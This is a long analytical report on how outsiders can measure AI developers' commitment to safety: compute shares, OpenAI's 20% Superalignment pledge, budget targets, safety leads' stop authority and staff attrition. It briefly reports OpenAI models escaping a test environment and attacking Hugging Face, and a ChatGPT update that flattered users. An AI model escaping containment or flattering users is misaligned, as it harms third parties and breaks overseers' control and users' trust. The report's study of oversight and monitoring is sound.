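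News reports give different meanings for a second figure, 12%. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven R&D, where AI systems do much of the research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute.

If IT之家 is right, safety gets twice as large a share of compute in AI-driven research as in Anthropic's research overall. AI-driven research could then use at most half of R&D compute, because 12% of anything larger would exceed the 6% total. EconoTimes' version, in which the 12% has nothing to do with safety, seems more likely. It reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know what share they already use. Both accounts agree on the 6%, so that is the figure to use for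 safety.

The same publication also reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To produce this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude assess how far AI had automated them. The result is a share of tasks, which is easy to misread as a share of compute. The two can be very different, since a single training run may use more chips than thousands of small jobs.

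Anthropic calls the 6% conservative for two reasons. It did not count work that improves both capabilities and safety, and it left out a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers. Work that improves both presumably includes most training on human feedback, so another developer that counted such training as safety could report a much higher share for the same work. In Dean and Larsen's example, including the classifiers doubles safety's share of all compute.

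Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share does not directly measure effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that shows good safety research can be cheap. It tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured how much of the gap could be closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written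 the scoring rules.

Cancelling projects of that size barely changes the share of compute spent on safety. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on R&D compute, $60 million of it on safety, cancelling 50 projects like the one with the Claude agents would lower the safety share from 6% to 5.9%. Adding a $100 million training run for a new model instead would lower it to 5.5%, even though safety researchers would have lost nothing.

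Such swings are a particular problem for an estimate that covers about a week. In the hypothetical firm with 40 units of R&D compute, suppose one large training run uses 10 of them. When the run ends and those chips serve customers for a while, safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6% to 8% with no change in safety work. A monthly series would show such jumps. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's 6% was typical of its year.

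Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and says that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. The outside evaluators it plans to embed might eventually provide these. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

The nearest figure from OpenAI is an overhead of about 20%, which compares the compute used for safety monitoring with the compute used for the work it covers. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and introduced new safety monitoring. If 100 units of work need 20 more for monitoring, then monitoring takes 20 of 120 units, or 16.7%. Monitoring's share of all R&D compute depends on how much of the work OpenAI monitors. In the invented firm, monitoring all 40 units of R&D would add 8 units. Monitoring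 only 10 units of work by AI agents would add 2, or 4.8% of the new R&D total.

OpenAI's 20% therefore does not show that it devotes a larger share of its compute to safety than Anthropic does. Monitoring compute also grows with the amount of work being monitored. If OpenAI's agents did twice as much work, monitoring them would take roughly twice as much compute, even if no action were checked more closely.

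Monitoring is safety work, but it would be barely reflected in a headcount. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. One or two people could plausibly read those 50. The compute used by the automated monitors is a much better guide to the scale of the monitoring than headcount, though not to its quality.

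### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people.

The words "to date" fixed the base at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If it had 100 units then, it promised 20. If its compute later grew tenfold, those 20 units would be 2% of the total, and providing them would still fulfill the pledge. "Secured" is also vague, because it could mean only chips already running or also include capacity that a supplier had agreed to deliver later.

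The phrase "over the next four years" was even more open to interpretation. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the amount. The source said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the rest in the fourth year. The table shows what each schedule would mean if OpenAI's compute grew tenfold between the first year and the fourth, which is an invented figure. The percentages are shares of each year's compute.

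| Year | OpenAI's compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units a year, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 215 | 9.3% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 464 | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| All four years | 1,779 | 4.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Even the most generous version is less than 5% of the compute used over the period. Many people who heard "20%" in 2023 probably thought it meant a fifth of OpenAI's compute for as long as the pledge lasted. That would have been 356 units in this example, more than four times the most generous version and almost 18 times the other two.

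OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months into the four years. Kahn, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

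A more precise figure has circulated since, on weaker evidence. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. The summary does not specify whether this is a share of the 2023 base or of OpenAI's compute at the time. If it is a share of the 2023 base, it fits the schedule that left most of the compute until the fourth year. A low share in the first year would therefore not prove on its own that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

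The refused requests are better evidence, because they show that the team wanted more compute than it got. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One of Kahn's sources said the lack of chips also held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Chips were probably scarce across the company, so a fair comparison would need the refusal rate for other teams. But only this team had a public promise of 20%, and it is hard to see why leadership would refuse the team's requests if it intended to keep that promise.

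In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the pledge more broadly, as a commitment of at least 20% of its secured compute to AI safety over several years, and said it was always meant for safety efforts across the company. By that description, the Superalignment team's allocation alone doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the pledge. An outsider would need to know how much compute went to all safety work and what OpenAI counted as safety work. If OpenAI counted training on human feedback, it might have met the target without giving the team any more compute.

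The 2023 announcement describes the work as controlling superintelligent systems, so Kahn's sources had good reason to think the compute was for them. Stating an annual amount in chip-hours and listing the eligible work would have prevented most of this dispute.

### What outsiders can infer about compute

Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute from chip purchases, data-centre leases and electricity supply. They can estimate the compute used to train a single model by multiplying the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the company achieves, and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Errors in these inputs also multiply, so an analyst who overestimates the number of chips, the efficiency and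 the duration by 25% each will get almost twice the true figure.

Another common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. This is reasonably accurate when both numbers are known, but frontier developers often keep them secret, so analysts may have to guess them from a model's price, speed or abilities.

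*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he is in a position to know the true amounts. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also argues that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability. This may explain part of the error, since an analyst who infers compute from a model's abilities will mistake a better algorithm for a larger training run.

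Overestimating a developer's total R&D makes the company look less committed to safety than it is. If a developer uses 2 units for safety out of 25 for R&D, an analyst who gets the safety figure right but puts R&D at 50 will report a safety share of 4% instead of 8%. Treating a model's training run as the whole of R&D has the opposite effect. It leaves out failed experiments, smaller test runs and models the company never released, so the total is too small and the safety share looks too large.

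The safety part of the ratio is much harder to estimate. A data centre can draw the same power whether its chips are training a new model or testing an old one for dangerous capabilities. Some papers report the compute behind their experiments, so an analyst could add up the published amounts to get a minimum. That minimum would be very low for a company that publishes little, and it would leave out almost all the compute used for classifiers and monitoring.

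Estimates of total compute can still help check what companies report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor must confirm both that the compute it can see is used as claimed and that the company has no other compute. Outsiders can do little to check the first but could help check the second. If a company's disclosure covers 70 units of compute and its chip purchases imply 100, the company has to explain the other 30. Kaplan's remark is a reason for caution, because an estimate that is too high would make an honest company appear to be hiding chips.

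Access to internal data does not remove the uncertainty either. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's question was broader than how a company divides its compute, but an evaluator with full access to the logs would still have to judge which of thousands of research jobs count as safety.

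In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published the history of their models' pretraining loss, a measure of capability that outsiders could not have estimated well. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company use loss, among other measurements, to set limits on capability. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. Such a rule would make the share of compute spent on safety less important, because a company that reached the milestone with a small share of its compute would still have met the requirement. But the rule works only if someone can tell when a company has reached the milestone, which is harder than measuring how much compute it uses.

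### Budgets and the one-third proposals

Unlike headcount or compute, money measures staff and chips on a single scale. The most prominent spending target is a third of AI R&D budgets. In 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D on safety, and it repeated the call in Beijing in 2024. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on both large technology companies and public funders to devote a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety.

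Anthropic's 6% is probably a smaller commitment than the third proposed in *Science*, but the size of the gap is uncertain, so closing it might not require the company to multiply its safety work by five or six. Anthropic's figure is a share of compute and excludes work that also improves capabilities, while the *Science* figure is a share of money and covers ethical use as well as safety. Safety research also seems to need more staff relative to chips than capability research does, so its share of money should be higher than its share of compute.

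Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on R&D, $8 billion of it on chips and $2 billion on staff. Safety takes 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff budget:

safety spending = 6% × $8 billion + 15% × $2 billion = $0.78 billion

Safety spending at this company is 7.8% of the R&D budget. Raising it to the proposed one-third would mainly require giving safety more chips, because chips account for 80% of the spending and hiring more safety staff could not close most of the gap. Even if every researcher at the company moved to safety, staff would make up only 20% of the budget, and safety would still need about 17% of the compute to reach a third.

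A company could also meet the target by cutting capabilities R&D. In an example from Dean and Larsen's plan to slow AI development, R&D outside capabilities rises from 4% to 11% of all compute, while capabilities R&D falls from 64% to 19%. The non-capabilities share of R&D compute then rises from about 6% to 37%, which is above a third. Compute for this work grows less than threefold, and most of the sixfold rise in its share comes from the cut to capabilities. Although people who want slower progress would welcome that cut, anyone who wants more safety research should also look at the absolute amount of compute it gets.

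The one-third figure is best understood as a judgement about priorities, since neither the *Science* article nor the Dialogues derived it from an estimate of how much safety research is needed. In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) tries to find a firmer basis for a target. The 25% target would apply once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where by ptd's reading safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of the cost of building a plant.

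The nuclear comparison is weak. Much of a nuclear plant's safety spending goes on physical barriers and backup equipment, and engineers have decades of evidence about which of these work. AI developers have no equivalent set of proven safety measures to buy. ptd concedes that 25% is too little for systems that capable, but defends it as a useful precedent that companies might accept. The proposal improves on OpenAI's 2023 pledge in one respect, because a target tied to capability takes effect when models become more dangerous, whichever year that is.

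### Why accounts do not show safety spending

Company accounts group costs by type or by business function, so they can follow all the accounting rules without including a total for safety. An alignment researcher's salary goes into R&D with other researchers' salaries. The cost of running classifiers on customer traffic is probably counted as part of providing the service, and some security staff may count as general overhead. Many developers are also private and need not publish full accounts. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's stock market filing in October still had many numbers to fill in. Even a complete filing would not normally separate safety research from the rest of R&D.

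To publish a safety budget, a company would have to decide whether to value its own compute at cost or at the price customers would pay. Suppose its safety team uses 10 million chip-hours a year, which cost the company $2 each to provide and could be sold for $6. That compute is worth $20 million at cost and $60 million at the selling price. Adding $20 million for staff brings the safety budget to either $40 million or $80 million. The lower figure is what the company spent, but the higher one, which counts the sales it gave up, is closer to what managers consider when customers are waiting for capacity.

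Published sums also differ in how firm they are. A pledge is a promise about future spending. An allocation is an amount management has budgeted, and a company may allocate less than it pledged or change the allocation later, as OpenAI did with compute every quarter. Spending is what the company has paid for or used. For example, a developer might pledge $400 million for safety over four years, allocate $60 million for the first year and spend only $45 million of that because hiring takes longer than expected. A tracker that recorded the pledge as first-year spending would overstate that year's spending almost ninefold. Adding the yearly allocations to the original pledge would count the same money twice.

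The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment is especially easy to misread. The Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced the commitment in October 2025, when OpenAI's restructuring left it with a stake of about 26% in the company. The money is for health research and technical work on "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI.

This sum should not be treated as OpenAI's safety budget, because the Foundation and the company have separate finances, even though the Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in the company. Curing diseases may be a good use of the money, but it does not make OpenAI's models safer. Resilience work could reduce the harm from AI, for instance by helping hospitals or power companies defend their computers. Most of that work would take place outside OpenAI, and it would not give the company's safety researchers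 more chips or colleagues.

The commitment is also a pledge, so its size is little guide to spending in any one year. Spending on AI resilience would be $250 million a year if it received a tenth of the money over ten years, or $2.5 billion a year if it received half over five years. Grants the Foundation has paid would be a sounder basis for an estimate. A tracker should record them as philanthropic funding for the wider field, except for any money that goes to OpenAI's own safety teams.

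## How much authority safety leads have

Staff and compute help a company find dangerous flaws in a model, but whether it then delays the release depends on who has the authority to decide. A safety lead may run a large team and still only be able to give advice.

### What outsiders can look for

Outsiders can find some evidence of most parts of a safety lead's authority, although nobody can count authority the way they count staff. Economists who study banks measure the standing of risk officers in a similar way.

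| Part of authority | Document that would show it | Event that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Organisation chart, staff memo or job advert | A reorganisation gives the lead a new manager |
| Stop authority | Safety framework that names who decides | The lead blocks a training run, internal use or a release |
| Protection from override | Rules on who can reject the lead's decision | An executive launches a model against the lead's advice |
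| Access to the board | Charter of a board committee, or an agreement with a regulator | The lead briefs directors without other executives present |
| Control of staff and compute | Budget with an amount reserved for safety | Management grants or refuses a request for chips |
| Time in post | Announcements of appointments and departures | The post changes hands or stays empty |

A safety lead may have the authority to block a model at only one of three stages: training, internal use or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly divides the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The early stages matter because a model can do harm before any customer gets it. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team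 that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI was still evaluating those models, so a lead who could only block releases would have had no formal power over them.

How much a safety lead's authority to stop a launch is worth depends on who can override it. If the lead advises and the chief executive decides, an objection delays a launch only when the chief executive takes it seriously. If both have to agree, either can block the launch. A lead whose decision only the board can reverse has even more formal power. But a chief executive who can't override a lead may be able to replace them, so job security and access to the board affect how freely a lead can use a veto.

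A lead also needs the resources to find problems. OpenAI refused compute requests from its Superalignment team, which suggests that the team's leads had little control over their own resources.

### Decision rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The main public source on stop authority is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Those of Amazon, Naver and xAI cover only deployment, those of Magic and NVIDIA cover only development, and Cohere's has neither.

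A framework can set conditions for halting development or deployment without giving a safety lead the power to halt either. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. Whether the risk has been sufficiently minimised is a matter of judgement, so much of the authority lies with whoever decides.

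At OpenAI, that person is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The group approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how an AI system could cause severe harm, but it can only advise on launches. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that OpenAI's leadership can override the group.

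The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can also review these decisions. The committee was not very independent at first. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, its original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, the chief scientist and the head of preparedness, so some would have been reviewing their own decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer on it.

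Fortune (2025) reported that officials in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. The committee he chairs can halt a release, and he can observe meetings of the for-profit company's board. Such agreements are stronger evidence of authority than a safety framework, which a company can rewrite on its own. But they do not give the safety lead inside the company a veto, and the committee can act only on what it learns from staff.

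Anthropic gives a larger role to a named official. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the version METR compared, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Before deploying a model, they share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The officer also oversees whether the policy has enough resources. The post therefore combines stop authority, access to the board, and some control over staff and money.

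In 2024, Anthropic gave this post to Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder. Colleagues are more likely to accept a delay from someone that senior. But Kaplan also helped lead the research that makes Anthropic's models more capable, so he was less independent than an officer who worked only on safety.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The framework leaves the review to "appropriate" governance bodies, and Google has several councils that could fill that role. The July 2026 index found it unclear which body, if any, can halt deployment independently of executives. One of the councils may be powerful in practice, but outsiders can't tell whose approval a launch needs and would struggle to work out who had approved a launch that went badly.

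Independence from executives is a demanding test. Anthropic's version 2.2 might not pass it either, because both decision-makers are executives. OpenAI passes only because of its board committee.

All twelve frameworks provide for updates, so anyone checking whether a company followed its own rules needs the version in force on the day of the launch.

### OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. According to Zeff's report on the memo in *WIRED*, Glaese had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

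Chen said the reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told *WIRED* that integration would give safety an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. His argument is reasonable, because a safety team that first sees a model a week before launch can do little except object, while one that works alongside the developers can change how they train it.

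Glaese reports to Chen, which worries critics because it makes one executive responsible both for developing models quickly and for the people who may need to slow that development down. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter article, argues that this structure matters more than the number of departures.

The change may be smaller than it looks, however. Stan notes that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years. Glaese, the teams' new boss, also came from alignment and so knows their work. The memo would be more informative if it explained what happens when Glaese wants to delay a model and Chen doesn't.

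A separate dispute in August concerned OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected an earlier story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its story but noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

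The two accounts agree that Scandinaro no longer runs preparedness and that separate leaders are responsible for each kind of risk, which is most of what matters for authority. They disagree mainly about whether those leaders and their staff still count as a team.

The Next Web argues that no single team now has the whole picture. It also quotes Jan Leike, a former co-lead of Superalignment, who thought OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". The article also gives the opposing case, that warnings from a central risk team can be filed away, while specialists who work alongside the engineers get them acted on. That seems right for problems that engineers can fix. It is less reassuring when the only remedy is to cancel a launch, since the specialists would then be opposing the people they work with every day.

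On paper, an objection to a launch from the leader for biological risks would now have to pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reached Altman. The Safety Advisory Group may offer a more direct route, but its leadership may have changed too. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in April 2025, according to Obsolete, and left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

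These changes would barely affect a staff count. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* also gives the figure of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI, attributes it to Kolter, and lists groups including safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy. Axios lists four recent departures: Heidecke, Agarwal, the head of ethics and the chief futurist. Even if all four were among the 200 and OpenAI replaced none of them, the total would fall by only 2%, to 196. Scandinaro stayed at the company, so his move would not change the total.

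Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. If all seven continued to work on safety, the safety headcount stayed the same even though the team no longer existed. To catch such changes, a tracker has to record who manages each safety team as well as how many people are in it.

### Turnover in the preparedness post

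Head of preparedness is the OpenAI post most closely tied to catastrophic risk, and it has changed hands often since the company set up the team in 2023.

| Period | Who led preparedness | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to another research role |
| Mid-2024 to April 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | Weng left the company, and Candela later left the post |
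| April 2025 to February 2026 | No separate head | OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to research on self-improving AI |
| From August 2026 | Separate leaders for each risk, under Jain | |

Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the early changes, and The Decoder reported Scandinaro's appointment. By this count, three people have led preparedness, or four if Weng is included. Including her is debatable because she and Candela oversaw the work as senior executives after Mądry's reassignment.

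OpenAI had no head of preparedness for about ten months, and it launched GPT-5 during that time. The company could evidently run its release process without one, perhaps because it had put safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. If so, the role may never have carried much formal power.

The job advert also suggests that the head of preparedness would have influence more than a veto. According to SiliconANGLE, the head would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its deployment, and this work would feed into release decisions. The salary reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) shows that OpenAI considered the job important, but not whether its holder could stop a launch.

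Short tenures probably weaken a safety lead whatever the formal rules are. Scandinaro had about five months, which is little time to learn how launches work at a new company, let alone build enough trust to delay one. The Next Web describes Scandinaro's new brief as narrower but, on most accounts, harder, so not every change of role is a demotion. A company-wide attrition rate would miss these moves, because Mądry and Scandinaro changed roles without leaving OpenAI.

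### How SaferAI scores risk governance

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well AI developers manage risk by comparing their published policies with good practice in older industries. Its rating has four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. The governance part covers six subjects:

- decision-making, including who is responsible for each risk and how the company decides whether to proceed
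- advice and challenge, such as a senior risk officer and people whose job is to question management's decisions
- audit, by an internal team and by outsiders
- oversight by a board committee or a similar body
- culture, including whether staff can speak up
- transparency about risks and about the governance structure itself

A company scores higher on these criteria if it has clear roles and several people who can challenge a decision. The criteria cover reporting lines, stop authority and access to the board reasonably well. None specifically measures how long people stay in their posts, so a company could replace its risk officer every six months and keep the same score.

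In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% for overall risk management, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is fragile. Governance makes up a quarter of the total, so OpenAI could have closed the two-point gap by scoring eight points higher on governance, which a few new written procedures might achieve.

Those results are from a year before OpenAI's reorganisation. Even a new rating might not reflect the reorganisation, because SaferAI relies mainly on published policies and OpenAI can change its reporting lines without changing its framework.

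### Unused powers and informal influence

The most serious weakness of all these indicators is that they measure only formal power. A safety lead may have a veto but never dare to use it, and a respected researcher with no title may persuade the chief executive to delay a model. Records of delayed or cancelled launches are valuable because they show what a company did when safety conflicted with its plans.

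OpenAI has several such cases from 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on a pause that followed the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also slowed development of its next model in early August, after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a critical threshold. In September, Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, reported that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. The August reports may describe overlapping decisions, so a tracker should check the dates before counting them as two stops.

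OpenAI evidently sometimes accepts delays for safety, but it is much harder to tell whether its safety leads caused them. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The company was also under pressure from politicians and regulators after the attack, so executives had reasons to slow down regardless of what their safety staff advised. A delay that nobody outside the company had asked for would be better evidence of a safety lead's authority.

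The public rarely learns when a company overrules its safety staff. One exception involved a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that the company launched the update anyway because other tests and trials with users looked good. The testers had no power to block the launch. Outsiders would probably never have heard about their doubts if users hadn't complained.

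The board committee's record is private too. According to a story that appeared in Fortune, Kolter cited the confidentiality of the committee's work and would not say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one.

Even a complete list of vetoes would be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each launch 20 models or major updates in a year, and neither safety lead vetoes any of them. At one company, the lead raises problems early and the company delays six launches to fix them. At the other, staff have learned that objections achieve nothing, so they make none. The number of launches that changed after a safety review would distinguish the two companies (six versus zero), but developers don't routinely publish it.

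Informal influence can also disappear without any change to the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, who then wrote an open letter to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff could once disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations, but that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to do so. As an example of influence without formal power, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees later signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*.

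The letter gives only one side of a dispute over why the three lost their jobs. But if Korbak and colleagues are right about the effect on their coworkers, OpenAI's safety staff have lost influence even though the company's framework and reporting lines have not changed. An outsider could check the claim by asking current employees, preferably through an anonymous survey that the company does not run.

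## Departures and attrition among safety staff

When someone leaves a safety team, the public sometimes hears about it within hours. This makes departures one of the few changes in safety capacity that outsiders can see as they happen. Analysts express them as an attrition rate:

attrition rate = staff who leave a group in a period ÷ the group's average size in that period

The attrition rate depends heavily on which group is counted. If four people leave a team of 20 within a safety staff of 200, the rate is 20% for the team and 2% for the whole staff. The 2% figure is more useful for measuring how much of a company's safety staff has left, but the 20% figure matters more if that team is the only one that tests for biological risks.

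Growth also affects the attrition rate. A group that grows from 100 to 200 people in a year and loses 15 has a rate of 10%, based on its average size of 150. Dividing by its starting size of 100 would give 15%.

Chance alone can produce alarming attrition rates in small teams. Suppose each member of a team of 20 has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The team will lose two people on average, but about 13% of the time it will lose four or more. Someone who follows six such teams will more likely than not see at least one lose a fifth or more of its members in a year, even if nothing is wrong at any of them.

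Annualizing departures from a short period can be even more misleading. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that several researchers responsible for safety guardrails at leading developers had publicly quit within a week. If four people leave a group of 200 in one week, multiplying by 52 gives a yearly rate of 104%, but if nobody else leaves that year, the true rate is about 2%.

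A week like that is a bad sample because people choose it for its departures. Departures also tend to cluster, since a reorganisation can prompt several people to leave at once and some staff wait until their shares vest (become theirs to keep). Product staff also leave in clusters. The Next Web notes that OpenAI lost its product chief, the head of its video generator Sora and a senior technology executive on a single day in April 2026. A twelve-month total, updated monthly, is much steadier than a weekly count.

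Trackers should date each exit by the person's last day, so that they don't count the same person once when the departure is announced and again when it happens. For example, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported on 9 July that the executive would leave on 24 July.

### Resignations, dismissals, transfers and moves to rivals

When someone resigns, the team loses that person's work until a replacement has learned the job. The reason for leaving helps predict what happens next. If a researcher left because management ignored a warning, colleagues may feel the same way. Outsiders can probably learn nothing about the company from a researcher leaving to start a family.

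A dismissal reduces the team's capacity as much as a resignation does, but the company made the choice. It could be evidence that management is less willing to tolerate dissent, or only that someone broke a rule. The company and the people it fired often disagree about which, as they do over the three safety employees OpenAI fired in October 2026. Press accounts also tend to mix dismissals with resignations. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) listed Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information, alongside colleagues who had resigned, and reproduced a post that called the departures an exodus, which suggests they were voluntary.

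An internal transfer may not reduce safety capacity. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, some of the researchers who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, according to Goldman. Later that year OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, and Fortune (2024) reported that its staff were moving to other teams. If the staff from these teams kept the same work and access to compute, safety capacity barely changed. But a company can also move a safety researcher to a product team, which reduces the number of people doing safety work but isn't counted as a departure.

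When safety staff move to a rival, one company's safety capacity falls and another's rises. People who leave Google DeepMind often join rivals. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, on the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If safety staff followed the same pattern, most of the safety capacity that DeepMind lost would have reappeared at a competitor, perhaps after a few months while the new arrivals learned unfamiliar systems.

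Adding up every company's departures overstates the loss to the industry because some people who leave one developer join another. Suppose ten safety researchers leave one developer in a year. Six take safety jobs at other developers, one joins a government testing institute, and three leave the field. Their old employer has lost ten safety researchers, developers as a whole have lost four, and the field has lost three.

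### Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI

The best-known estimate of attrition among safety staff dates from August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Goldman that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained. By that count, about 14 people, or nearly half (47%), had left.

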